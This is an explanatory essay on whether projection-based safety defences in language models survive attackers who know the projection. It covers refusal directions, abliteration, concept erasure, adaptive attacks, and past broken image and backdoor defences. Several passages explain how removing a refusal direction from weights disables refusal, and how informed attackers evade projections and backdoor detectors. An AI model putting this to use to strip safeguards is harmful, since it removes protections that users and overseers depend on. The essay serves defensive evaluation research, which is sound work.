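# Do Projection-Based Safety Defences Survive Attackers Who Know About the Projection?

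## What is a projection defence, and what does an informed attacker know?

A projection defence is a technique for making an AI model safer by editing the numbers inside it. The defender finds a direction in the model's internal computation that is associated with harmful behaviour, then subtracts the part of the computation that lies along it. The technique comes from interpretability research, which studies what the numbers inside neural networks represent. Most of the work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

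Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding ways around the training. Some write a prompt that gets the model to answer anyway (a jailbreak). Others train the model further on data that includes harmful examples until it stops refusing (harmful fine-tuning). Projection appeals to defenders because it takes little compute and doesn't depend on recognising any particular attack. If harmful behaviour has to pass through one direction, removing that direction stops every attack at once. But that assumption is very uncertain, and an attacker who knows which direction the defender removed has every reason to look for a way around the defence.

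### Activations and directions

When a language model reads a prompt, it turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which adds something to the numbers. The list at a given layer is called the activation. Just as two numbers fix a point on a page, an activation with several thousand numbers fixes a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. A direction in that space is a particular combination of changes to the numbers, such as a small increase in the first and a large decrease in the ninth. Many researchers suspect that models store concepts as directions, so that moving an activation in one direction would make the text more cheerful and moving it in another would make it more French.

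The usual way to find such a direction is the difference of means. Take two sets of examples, average the activations for each, and subtract:

r = (average activation on harmful examples) − (average activation on harmless examples)

Whatever the two sets have in common cancels out, and the peculiarities of individual prompts mostly average out. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this for 13 open chat models, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They computed a candidate vector for every layer and several token positions. They then chose as the refusal direction the candidate that best switched refusal on and off in a separate validation set without disturbing much else. Adding this vector made models refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds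 that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the vector made models answer harmful requests they had previously refused.

The resulting vector depends heavily on how the researcher sorts the examples. Arditi and colleagues sorted by whether the request was harmful. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) sorts by whether the model refused. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, use only harmful requests and compare those that got a harmful answer with those the model refused. All three methods are sensible, but there is no reason to expect them to produce the same vector, so a defender who refers to "the" harmful direction has chosen one way of sorting over the others.

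A researcher can also estimate the direction by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell the two sets apart. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that a probe may learn a different direction from the difference of means because that direction detects the concept more accurately. The difference of means estimates how activations move when the concept changes, provided the change follows a fixed direction and other factors stay the same. That movement is usually what matters for removal.

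### Removing a direction

To remove a direction, first scale it to length one and call the result v. The dot product v·h (multiply the matching entries and add them up) measures how far an activation h extends along v. Projection subtracts exactly that much:

h′ = h − (v·h)v

For example, let v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (10, 5). Then v·h = 6 + 4 = 10, so the part of h along v is 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8). Subtracting it leaves h′ = (4, −3), which has no component along v because v·h′ = 2.4 − 2.4 = 0.

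Now suppose an attacker can push the activation by changing the prompt. A push of (3, 4) has length 5 and points along v. It moves h to (13, 9), which projects to (4, −3), the same point as without the push, so the defence removes the push completely. A push of (4, −3) also has length 5 but is at right angles to v. It moves h to (14, 2), which projects to (8, −6), so the defence removes none of the push.

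To remove several directions, the defender puts them side by side as the columns of a matrix Q and computes

h′ = h − QQᵀh

where Qᵀh lists how far h extends along each direction and multiplying by Q rebuilds the part of h to subtract. The columns must have length one and be perpendicular to each other, because subtracting two overlapping directions separately would take their shared part away twice. Any set of directions can be converted into perpendicular ones that cover the same subspace, meaning the same set of combinations. In the two-dimensional example, removing a second direction would leave nothing. Real models have far more room. Fel and colleagues work with an image model, DINOv2, whose activations have 384 numbers, which is small by the standards of language models. Removing ten directions there still leaves 374 dimensions free.

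Arditi and colleagues apply the one-direction formula at every layer and every token position, since a later layer could otherwise write the direction back in. They also show that the same edit can be made to the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. For each weight matrix W that writes into the activation, the edit is W′ = W − vvᵀW, and the edited model behaves just as if its activations were being projected while it runs. They used projection as an attack, removing the refusal direction to disable refusal. Doing this to the weights of a downloadable model is called abliteration. A projection defence uses the same arithmetic with a different choice of v.

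Projection sets the component along v to zero, which may not be a normal value for the model. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) notes that the edited activation might therefore not be meaningful, and reports that removing the direction from one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, made it produce nonsense.

### Where defenders apply it

Defenders use projection in three places, most directly on the model's activations while it answers. Wei and colleagues propose a defence of this kind, JRS-Rem, for models that read images as well as text. When an added image shifts the activation along a jailbreak direction by more than a threshold, JRS-Rem subtracts that shift.

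A defender can also project activations during training, so that the model has to learn its task without the removed direction. Fel and colleagues include this as a baseline in a test where an image classifier could tell land birds from water birds by the scenery alone. The baseline removes the scenery direction, using the same operation that a defender would use to remove a harmful one.

The third place is the weight update. Fine-tuning changes a weight matrix by ΔW, and a defender who controls the training process can filter ΔW before it takes effect. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents GuardSpace, which filters updates so that they leave the model's computation on a chosen set of harmful prompts unchanged. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) instead keeps the part of an update that lies in a subspace associated with safety training.

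The notation in these papers is easy to confuse. In the formula above, Q holds the directions to remove, but Zhang and colleagues write their projector as P = Q̂Q̂ᵀ, where Q̂ holds the directions to keep. Removing a few listed directions leaves the attacker all the others, whereas keeping only the listed directions limits the attacker to those, which may be many or few.

Researchers often group projection with steering, which adds a vector instead of removing one. The standard steering defence pushes activations towards refusal:

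h′ = h + λr

where r is the refusal direction and λ sets the strength. Take two activations that extend 10 and 4 units along some direction. Projection brings both to 0, and any information in the difference between them disappears from that direction. Steering by 6 units takes them to 16 and 10, still 6 apart. Steering can also make a model refuse things it should answer, because the push applies to every prompt.

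*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen et al., 2025) deals with that problem by replacing the fixed push with a learned matrix that produces roughly r for malicious prompts and roughly nothing for benign ones. It contains a projection, which is probably why people group it with the projection defences. But the projection protects benign prompts from the steering and does not remove anything harmful, so evidence about AlphaSteer is of little use in judging whether removing a harmful direction works.

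### What the attacker controls and knows

Whether a defence works depends on the attacker. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote the standard advice on testing defences for image classifiers, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They ask every defender to state a threat model, which sets out what the attacker wants, knows and can do. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists six attacker capabilities in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. For projection defences, three kinds of attacker control cover most cases.

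An attacker who controls only inputs sends prompts or images to a model that someone else runs. This attacker can't remove the projection and can only influence the model's activations through the choice of input. An attacker who supplies fine-tuning data uses a service that trains a copy of the model on customers' examples. The company still runs the training code, including any projection, but the attacker chooses what behaviour the examples train for. An attacker who holds the weights has downloaded the model and can change it in any way. If the projection is an extra line of code, this attacker can delete it. If the developer built the projection into the weights or used it during training, the attacker can train the model further and see whether the suppressed behaviour returns.

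What an attacker knows about the defence is separate from what they control. The least informed attacker does not know that a projection exists. A better-informed one knows that the defender projects something out, but not which vectors, and the best-informed one has the exact vectors and the code. A white-box attacker can read the model's weights, activations and gradients (which measure how a small change in one number would alter the output), but may still control only the inputs. For example, if a company builds its chatbot on an openly available model and adds a projection, an attacker can download the same model, add the same projection, work out an input at home and then send it to the company. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) distinguishes white-box access from two weaker kinds, in which the attacker sees only the model's output probabilities or only its text.

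A defender who relies on keeping the vectors secret breaks a long-standing rule of security engineering. The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs held in the nineteenth century that a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning and give two tests for anything a defender wants to treat as a key. It must be easy to replace if it leaks, and an attacker who can query the system must not be able to extract it.

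A harmful direction is hard to protect through secrecy. It is a property of the model, so a defender whose vector leaks can't replace it with a random one, which would have no particular connection to harm. Anyone with the weights can also easily estimate it again. Wei and colleagues found that 50 jailbroken and 50 refused examples gave almost the same direction as their full dataset. When they estimated the direction in nine ways, from three datasets with three types of image each, every pair of estimates had a cosine similarity above 0.7 (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular). Such estimates can still be up to about 45 degrees apart, so an attacker working from different data gets only a rough copy. For openly available models, though, an attacker who knows that a projection exists can approximate it. Secrecy helps more when the weights are private, but a defender who counts on that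 is relying on the secrecy of the weights rather than on the projection.

A meaningful test of a defence uses an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence and optimised against the defended system. Reusing older jailbreaks does not qualify. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to an attacker who is unaware of the defence an "absolute bare-minimum". Nasr and colleagues tested two defences that rearrange the prompt instead of using projection. A benchmark's stock attacks had success rates as low as 1% against these defences, while an attack adapted to them succeeded more than 95% of the time.

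Those percentages are attack success rates, the share of attempts that get the attacker what they want. For jailbreaks, that means the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Papers measure this differently. Hsu and colleagues count a success whenever the reply contains none of a list of refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry". Wei and colleagues use three judges, one of them a keyword check, and count a success when at least two classify the reply as harmful. The difference matters especially for projection, which can reduce a model's output to incoherent text. Because that text contains no refusal phrase, Hsu and colleagues' method would count it as a successful attack, while Wei and colleagues' probably wouldn't.

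### The question, stated precisely

Can an attacker reach the same harmful result with little or no component along the removed directions, and at what extra cost?

With the basic formula, every activation has v·h′ = 0 after the projection, so an attacker who controls inputs must search for one whose remaining activation, the part at right angles to v, still leads the later layers to a harmful answer. If the defence only acts above a threshold, as JRS-Rem does, the attacker can also try to stay under it. An attacker who supplies data needs to cause a weight update that passes the filter and still removes the model's safety training. An attacker who holds the weights needs further training that brings the behaviour back by some other route.

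People disagree about whether a defence succeeds if it only increases the resources an attack needs. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG, a well-known automated attack, already takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a 20-token suffix. A projection that multiplied this by ten would put off casual attackers, but perhaps nobody with money to spend. Nasr and colleagues give their attackers plenty of computing power, on the grounds that a defence which a cluster of processors can break in a day should not count as secure in the way that a cipher is. That is the right standard for a claim that a defence can't be broken. But a company choosing between imperfect defences can still benefit from one that greatly increases the queries, training examples or computing time an attack needs. It also helps if attackers have to damage the model to get past the projection, because the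 damaged model may comply with every request but give wrong answers about chemistry.

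## What does removing a direction guarantee?

Projecting out a direction guarantees that nothing remains along it. A defender wants a stronger guarantee, that the rest of the model can no longer recover the harmful concept from the edited activations. The closest thing to a proof of this comes from research on concept erasure, which grew largely out of work on fairness. Researchers wanted, for example, to stop a classifier that sorts CVs from using the applicant's gender, so they looked for ways to remove gender information from its activations. They found an exact condition for erasure, but meeting it protects against a much weaker opponent than a determined jailbreaker.

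### The exact guarantee

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the activations, so with two classes its prediction depends on a single direction, which INLP projects out. That classifier no longer works, but a newly trained one can often still beat chance, because several directions may each carry part of the concept. INLP therefore repeats these steps until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the more common class. Ravfogel and colleagues call a concept in this state linearly guarded.

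In a test on word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers, a linear classifier could initially tell male-associated words from female-associated ones with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of INLP, accuracy fell to 49.3%. Ten rounds lowered it to 54.4%, whereas removing ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "he" and "she", lowered it only to 80.7%, so people are evidently not very good at identifying the directions that encode a concept.

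Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced the repeated search with a theorem. They proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation:

E[X | Z = i] = E[X] for every class i

where X is the activation, Z is the class and E means the average. "Beat" here refers to any convex loss, a family that includes the cross-entropy loss commonly used to train classifiers. With a convex loss, the average loss over several predictions is never lower than the loss of their average. So replacing every prediction in a class with the class's average prediction can only help the classifier. But a linear classifier's average prediction for a class is just its prediction at the class's average activation. If all the averages coincide, that prediction is the same for everyone, which makes it a constant guess. Conversely,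 if the averages differ, a classifier that leans slightly towards the difference does better than a constant.

The difference-of-means direction r is the difference between two class averages, so projecting out r removes the whole difference, and a single projection meets the condition. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) had already found in experiments that one such projection guarded gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP.

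LEACE, the method that Belrose and colleagues built on their theorem, meets the same condition while changing the activations as little as possible. For two classes, the two edits look like this:

Plain projection: h′ = h − r (rᵀh) / (rᵀr)

LEACE: h′ = h − r (rᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)) / (rᵀΣ⁻¹r)

Here μ is the overall average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries of the activation vary together. Both edits move the activation along r, but by different amounts, because LEACE accounts for correlations between entries and measures from the average activation instead of from zero.

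LEACE can remove far fewer dimensions than INLP. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) from the language model BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left a classifier above chance. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) also found INLP less precise. In two of its three cases, random projections hurt the model's main task more than INLP did, so the damage from INLP was weak evidence that the model needed the concept.

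### Where the guarantee stops

Harmful and harmless prompts can have equal averages and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose that after erasure two harmful prompts are at −3 and +3 along some direction, and two harmless ones are at −1 and +1. Both averages are 0, so the condition holds. But squaring the numbers gives 9 for each harmful prompt and 1 for each harmless one, which separates them. Even without squaring, a cut-off at 2 labels three of the four correctly. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the count of correct labels is not a convex loss. It still matters to a defender, because the neurons in a language model apply something close to a cut-off.

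In real activations, a small neural network can recover an erased attribute even when a linear classifier does little better than guessing. After INLP reduced the linear classifier's accuracy to 49.3%, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small neural network on the same word vectors, and it recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used LEACE to erase facial attributes, such as high cheekbones, from the activations of four image models. An attacker's score was its chance of ranking a random face with the attribute above a random face without it, so 0.5 is guessing. On new images, a linear attacker scored between 0.54 and 0.55, while a small neural network scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

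Erasing nonlinear information as well is much harder. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that a suitable classifier could still partly recover the concept after earlier nonlinear methods were applied. They report that their own method does better. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) also describes the guarantees of previous nonlinear methods as limited. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) achieves perfect erasure in a toy example by mapping each member of one group exactly onto a member of the other. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, in general, protecting a concept from all nonlinear classifiers without wrecking the activations requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose.

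However, a classifier that recovers a concept doesn't prove that the model uses it. The model's later layers were trained on the original activations and may not respond to whatever nonlinear trace remains. Belrose and colleagues have good evidence that linear erasure removes information that models need. When they erased part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA 7B, the model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An attacker who controls only inputs therefore benefits from leftover information only if the existing layers respond to it. An attacker who holds the weights can retrain those layers, so the neural-network classifiers in these experiments better indicate what that attacker could recover.

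The guarantee also applies only at the layer where the defender made the edit. Later layers can rebuild the concept from information elsewhere in the activation or at other token positions, as Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues observed in BERT (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020). Editing every layer helps, but each edit changes what the following layers compute, so directions estimated on the unedited model may no longer fit. Belrose and colleagues therefore fit and apply LEACE one layer at a time, using activations that already include the edits to earlier layers. Arditi and colleagues instead used a single vector at every layer to remove refusal. This clears that vector throughout the model but doesn't guarantee equal averages, except perhaps at the layer where they estimated it.

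The averages are exactly equal only for the examples the defender used to estimate the direction, and approximately equal for any others. A linear classifier trained and tested on those examples after LEACE will score exactly 0.5 by construction, so the defender can't learn anything about new prompts from that test. He and colleagues show that, when the concept is strongly encoded, the squared leftover difference between the averages, measured relative to the natural spread of the data, scales with d/n, where d is the number of entries in the activation and n is the number of examples. Arditi and colleagues' 256 prompts are few for activations with several thousand entries.

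And that is the error for new examples of the same kind. Ravfogel and colleagues state that their method assumes the training data come from the same distribution as the test data, but an attacker will deliberately look for inputs that don't. One easy way to do this is to stick to a single topic. Suppose 80% of the harmful prompts in the defender's data concern chemistry, and 80% of the harmless ones concern poetry. After erasure, the average positions along some direction might be:

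| | Chemistry | Poetry | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2 | −3 | 1 |
| Harmless | 5 | 0 | 1 |

The overall averages match, so the theorem applies. But within chemistry, harmful prompts are still 3 units away from harmless ones, and the attacker may want to ask only about chemistry.

These numbers are invented, but He and colleagues found the same effect in hospital data. They took chest X-rays that a hospital might share for detecting collapsed lungs, and used LEACE to hide whether the patient had a chest tube. Over all patients, their best attacker scored 0.804 at detecting the tube, below the 0.886 that anyone could get from the diagnosis alone, so the erased data appeared to leak nothing extra. Among patients with the same diagnosis, though, an attacker still scored 0.771. They also prove that when the concept is correlated with the task, no edit, with LEACE or any other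 method, can equalise the averages both overall and within each group while keeping the linear information that the task needs. Harmful requests are surely correlated with topic, so I expect a defender's harmful direction to have the same weakness.

### What a near miss costs the attacker

The direction may also be wrong. A simple model roughly illustrates how much this matters, though it does not measure any real system.

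Suppose the later layers judge how harmful to be by reading the activation along a single direction w of length one, so that a larger w·h means a more harmful answer. The defender estimates this direction imperfectly and removes v, which lies at an angle θ to w. After the projection, the later layers read

w·h′ = w·h − cos θ (v·h) = (w − cos θ v)·h

The vector in brackets has length sin θ. An attacker who pushes the activation in the best remaining direction therefore keeps a fraction sin θ of the effect, and has to push 1/sin θ times as hard to get the full effect.

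| Cosine between v and w | Share of the effect left | Effort needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.71 | 1.4 times |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.67 times |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 3.2 times |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 7.1 times |
| 1.00 | 0 | no effort is enough |

Even if the defender's estimate has a cosine of 0.95 with the true direction, the attacker only has to push about three times as hard. With a cosine of 0.7, which is how far apart Wei and colleagues' estimates could be, the attacker would have to push only 40% harder.

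The same calculation applies when the defender finds only part of the direction. Suppose w has equal components along m perpendicular directions and the defender removes k of them. The fraction of the effect that remains is √((m − k)/m). With m = 10, removing one direction leaves 0.95 of the effect, removing five leaves 0.71, and removing nine leaves 0.32.

"Effort" here is the length of a push in activation space, which doesn't convert directly into queries or computing time. An attacker who works through prompts can't push the activation in any direction, so a detour could be much harder than the table shows.

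The bottom row of the table matters most. If the model reads harm along one direction and the defender removes exactly that direction, then w·h′ = 0 for every possible input, including inputs that the defender never imagined. It makes no difference how cleverly the attacker searches. So when an informed attacker beats a projection, at least one of three things must have happened:

- The defender's estimate was wrong.
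- The model has several separate readouts for harm, and the defender missed some. This is worse than missing part of one readout, because each missed readout at right angles to the removed directions keeps its full strength.
- Later layers recomputed the concept nonlinearly from what remained.

A better estimate fixes the first problem, and removing more directions may fix the second, but neither will necessarily help with the third. If an experiment shows only that an attack succeeded, a defender can't tell from it which remedy to try.

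### A direction that missed its target

Estimates of a direction are sometimes wrong. In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo (2026) removed the refusal direction, estimated by the standard difference of means, from eight chat models. Llama-3.2-3B still opened 86% of its answers to harmful requests with a refusal, and the attack success rate rose only from 6.7% to 10.3%. From this result alone, one might conclude that the model encodes refusal in many directions or nonlinearly.

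Dang and Ngo found a more mundane explanation. They made their edit after the last layer, where the activation feeds almost directly into the scores for the next token, so they could calculate the effect exactly. Removing a direction shifts each token's score by a fixed amount for that token, multiplied by the cosine between the activation and the direction, so the edit does little when that cosine is small.

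Last-layer activations cluster far from zero, around a shared direction that Dang and Ngo call the common mode. In Llama-3.2-3B, the difference of means had a cosine of 0.438 with the common mode of harmless prompts, so it pointed partly in a direction that all prompts share. The average cosine with the estimated direction was −0.28 for harmless prompts and 0.32 for harmful ones, so the edit disturbed both about equally.

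Their fix, centred ablation, applies projection to the direction itself. If u is the difference of means scaled to length one and m is the common mode, also of length one, they compute

u′ = u − (m·u)m

and rescale the result to length one before removing it from the activations. The average cosine for harmless prompts went to zero and the one for harmful prompts rose to 0.58. Only 19% of answers now opened with a refusal, and attack success reached 56.7%. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar though smaller improvement, from 33.6% to 62.6%. The corrected direction for Llama-3.2-3B lies only about 26 degrees from the original, so a modest error in geometry can make a large difference to behaviour.

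The problem was partly the vector and partly the zero point. Dang and Ngo also tried keeping the original direction but moving each activation to the harmless average instead of to zero. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* had proposed this correction, and they applied it at the last layer. On Llama-3.2-3B it gave an attack success rate of 69.1%, higher than centred ablation, so the original vector was good enough to switch off most refusals once the zero point was corrected. However, the edit also substantially rewrote 72% of the model's harmless answers, compared with 26% for centred ablation.

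A direction that is easy to detect is not necessarily worth removing. Among the directions that Dang and Ngo tested, the one that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was the least effective to remove. A defender who picks a harmful direction by training the most accurate probe may therefore pick a poor one to remove.

Their evidence covers only one direction at the last layer of eight models, while many projection methods work at earlier layers, where no exact formula exists. They were also removing refusal, as an attacker would. But a defender who estimates a harmful direction in the same way could make the same mistake, and harmful answers would then get through even without an informed attack.

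A better estimate doesn't always help either. On the other six models, centring changed attack success by less than three points. In Gemma-2-9B, it stopped the text from becoming repetitive and removed the opening refusal, but 116 of 240 answers still deflected the request, and attack success stayed near 14%. Dang and Ngo fitted a second direction to the deflections and found it nearly perpendicular to the first. Removing only the second direction achieved nothing, and switching between the two worked no better than centred ablation alone. A poor estimate of a single direction therefore doesn't explain why Gemma-2-9B fails to comply.

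## What happened to earlier defences built on projection?

Researchers defended models with projection for years before anyone tried it on chatbots, and those defences mostly fared badly against attackers who knew about them. The earliest cases concern adversarial images, which are ordinary pictures with changes too small for a person to notice that cause an image classifier to mislabel them. Later cases concern poisoned training data and biased word vectors.

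### Principal components

In 2016, two groups noticed that adversarial images leave traces in the last components of a principal component analysis (PCA), where ordinary images have values close to zero. PCA ranks perpendicular directions by how much a dataset varies along them. For a set of photographs, the first few components capture broad patterns of light and dark, and the pictures barely differ along the last ones.

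Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, built a detector that measured each image along its lowest-ranked components and flagged images whose values were unusually spread out. It perfectly separated clean images from those made by a simple one-step attack. Against an attack that takes many small steps, it ranked a random adversarial image above a random clean one 100% of the time on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 92.8% of the time on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They also tested an attack designed to evade the detector by keeping the spread within the normal range. This attack failed on every MNIST digit and on 92% of CIFAR-10 images.

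Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, looked at a network's activations, which is closer to what projection defences do today. Their first classifier used the last components and recognised adversarial images with more than 99% accuracy. They abandoned it because those components contribute almost nothing to the network's decision, so an attacker who knew about the classifier could erase the traces it relied on without weakening the attack. Li and Li replaced it with a detector that used summary statistics from several layers.

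Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, used projection to remove part of each input rather than to detect attacks. They kept only the top components and trained the classifier on those. They reasoned that a classifier can only use a component that barely varies by giving it a large weight, which lets an attacker change the output by slightly altering that component.

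Projecting MNIST images onto 80 of their 784 components protected a linear classifier fairly well. An attack that fooled the undefended classifier 99% of the time succeeded 2% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the projection and about 20% when the attacker did. Accuracy on ordinary digits fell by only 0.22%. For neural networks, the gain against informed attackers was smaller, between 1.5 and 2.2 times by the paper's measure of robustness. According to the paper, the defence forces attackers to make larger changes to the input but does not rule out attacks.

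In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) then tested ten detection methods from seven papers, including these three, and evaded all ten.

Carlini and Wagner first worked out why Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector did so well on MNIST. The digits sit in the middle of a 28-by-28 grid, so the border pixels are almost always zero, and the last 74 principal components consist mostly of these pixels. The usual attacks change pixels all over the image, including the border, and the detector was picking up the border changes. On CIFAR-10, where the border pixels vary as much as the rest, Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack produced no detectable difference.

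The attacks did not need to leave these traces. Suppose the classifier scores an image by taking its dot product with w = (0.6, 0.8, 0), where the third number stands for the border. An attack that adds (3, 4, 5) to the image changes the score by 1.8 + 3.2 + 0 = 5, and the detector easily picks up the 5 added to the border. An attacker who knows this can add (3, 4, 0) instead, which changes the score by the same amount without triggering the detector.

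A projection hinders an informed attacker only to the extent that the model was using what the projection removes. If the classifier instead relied on the third number, say with w = (0.6, 0, 0.8), an attacker who had to leave that number alone would need a push 1.67 times as long for the same effect. This probably explains why Bhagoji and colleagues got a real benefit with linear classifiers, which put large weights on many of the low-ranked components.

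With neural networks, even that benefit mostly disappeared. Carlini and Wagner trained 26 versions of Bhagoji and colleagues' defence, which kept between 9 and 784 components. The best version kept 25, and an attacker had to change images nearly three times as much to fool it as to fool the version that kept all 784. But both versions used an old-fashioned network design, and even the better one was easier to fool than almost any standard, undefended convolutional network. When Carlini and Wagner tested a convolutional network with and without the projection, the projection added no robustness.

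The same experiment finished off Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector, because an attack confined to the top components leaves the ones it watches untouched. Li and Li's replacement detector didn't even need an informed attacker. Against Carlini and Wagner's standard attack, its first stage caught 62% of adversarial MNIST images while wrongly flagging 37% of clean ones. (Li and Li had tested it on larger photographs, which Carlini and Wagner did not repeat.)

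Hendrycks and Gimpel's own informed attack most likely failed because they searched badly. They added a penalty for unusual values to an existing attack, whereas Carlini and Wagner restricted the attack to safe components from the start. Carlini and Wagner had a similar experience with another detector, which randomly switches off neurons and checks whether the answer changes. It still caught their first informed attack 60% of the time. After they rewrote the attack's objective, the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

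### Projecting onto natural images

The next generation of defences projected onto a curved surface of natural-looking images instead of a flat subspace. Natural images make up a tiny fraction of all possible grids of pixels, and a generative model trained on photographs learns roughly which grids those are. A defender can therefore move each incoming image to the nearest natural-looking one before classifying it.

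*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) used a model that assigns a probability to every pixel value given the pixels before it. The defence goes through the image and changes each value, within a small range, to the most probable one. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the strongest attack was 32% with the best earlier defence tested and 70% with a version of PixelDefend combined with extra training.

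Song and colleagues considered an attack on the whole system and argued that it would be hard. Such attacks follow the gradient, and the purification step was such a deep computation that the gradient vanished. They took about ten hours to generate 100 attack images, none of which fooled the defence. They promised to release their code and invited others to try attacking the system.

*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) uses a generator G, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into an image. For each input x, it searches for the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖², the squared distance between the generated image and the input, then classifies G(z) instead of x. Samangouei and colleagues reported that the defence withstood attackers with full knowledge of it, and they also expected the search step to make gradient attacks difficult.

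In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed that most of the protection came from this difficulty. They coined the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design leaves an attacker without a useful gradient. Adversarial images still exist, but the usual search can't find them. They examined nine ICLR 2018 defences whose papers claimed, without proof, that they could withstand white-box attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits on attackers that each paper had set.

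The attack on PixelDefend exploited the fact that purification barely changes an image. It ran the defence normally but computed the gradient as if the purification step did nothing. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but good enough over many steps. The attack reduced the accuracy of PixelDefend with an ordinary classifier from a claimed 46% to 9%.

Defense-GAN was only partly broken. Athalye and colleagues looked for adversarial images that its generator could produce exactly. They found one every time, with changes less than 1.5 times as large as those needed to fool an undefended classifier. A perfect projection would leave these images unchanged, so it would offer no protection against them. The real Defense-GAN projects imprecisely, and its remaining protection came from these errors, which often stopped such images from fooling the classifier. A second attack, which allowed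 for the errors, still only cut accuracy to 55%.

The linear projections that defenders use on language models are easier to evaluate than PixelDefend. The gradient of h − (v·h)v is easy to compute exactly, so the projection doesn't hide anything from an attacker who differentiates through it. The defence therefore gets no protection from obfuscated gradients, and they are a less likely explanation than they were for PixelDefend if an informed gradient attack fails against a plain linear projection.

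### Poisoned training data

Some attackers supply training examples instead of inputs. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small mark, or trigger, to some training images and gives them all the same label, for example "bird". The trained network works normally on images without the trigger but classifies images containing it as "bird".

Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, found that poisoned examples tend to stand out in the network's activations. For each label, their defence subtracts the average activation from each example's activation and finds the direction along which the results vary most (the top singular direction). It then discards the examples that lie furthest out along that direction and retrains the network. The defence removes data points rather than changing activations, but it relies on the same assumption as a projection defence,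 that the harm shows up along a direction the defender can find. In most of their tests on CIFAR-10, it removed nearly all of the poisoned examples and the backdoor stopped working.

Whether poisoned examples separate from clean ones in a network's activations depends on the attacker's methods. A standard trigger always comes with the wrong label, so the network learns to treat it as a very strong signal, which separates the poisoned examples from the rest. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2023) designed poison that weakened the link between the trigger and the wrong label. The network learned to combine the trigger with ordinary features of the image, and the poisoned examples stayed among the clean ones. The backdoor still worked most of the time, and it evaded defences that look for separation in the activations, including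 spectral signatures.

This attacker had less access than the ones who broke PixelDefend. The attack required no access to the network or its activations, only knowledge of what the defender would look for. Someone who uploads examples to a company's fine-tuning service is in roughly the same position.

### Debiased word vectors

The last case involves no attacker. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?*, estimated a gender direction from word pairs such as "he" and "she", then projected it out of the vectors for words that should be gender-neutral. Afterwards "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he", so by that measure the bias was gone.

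Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested what gender bias remained after debiasing. "Nurse" no longer leaned towards "she", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "hairdresser" because all these words had moved together. A standard clustering program split the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words into two groups without gender labels. The groups matched the original bias 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. A classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3%.

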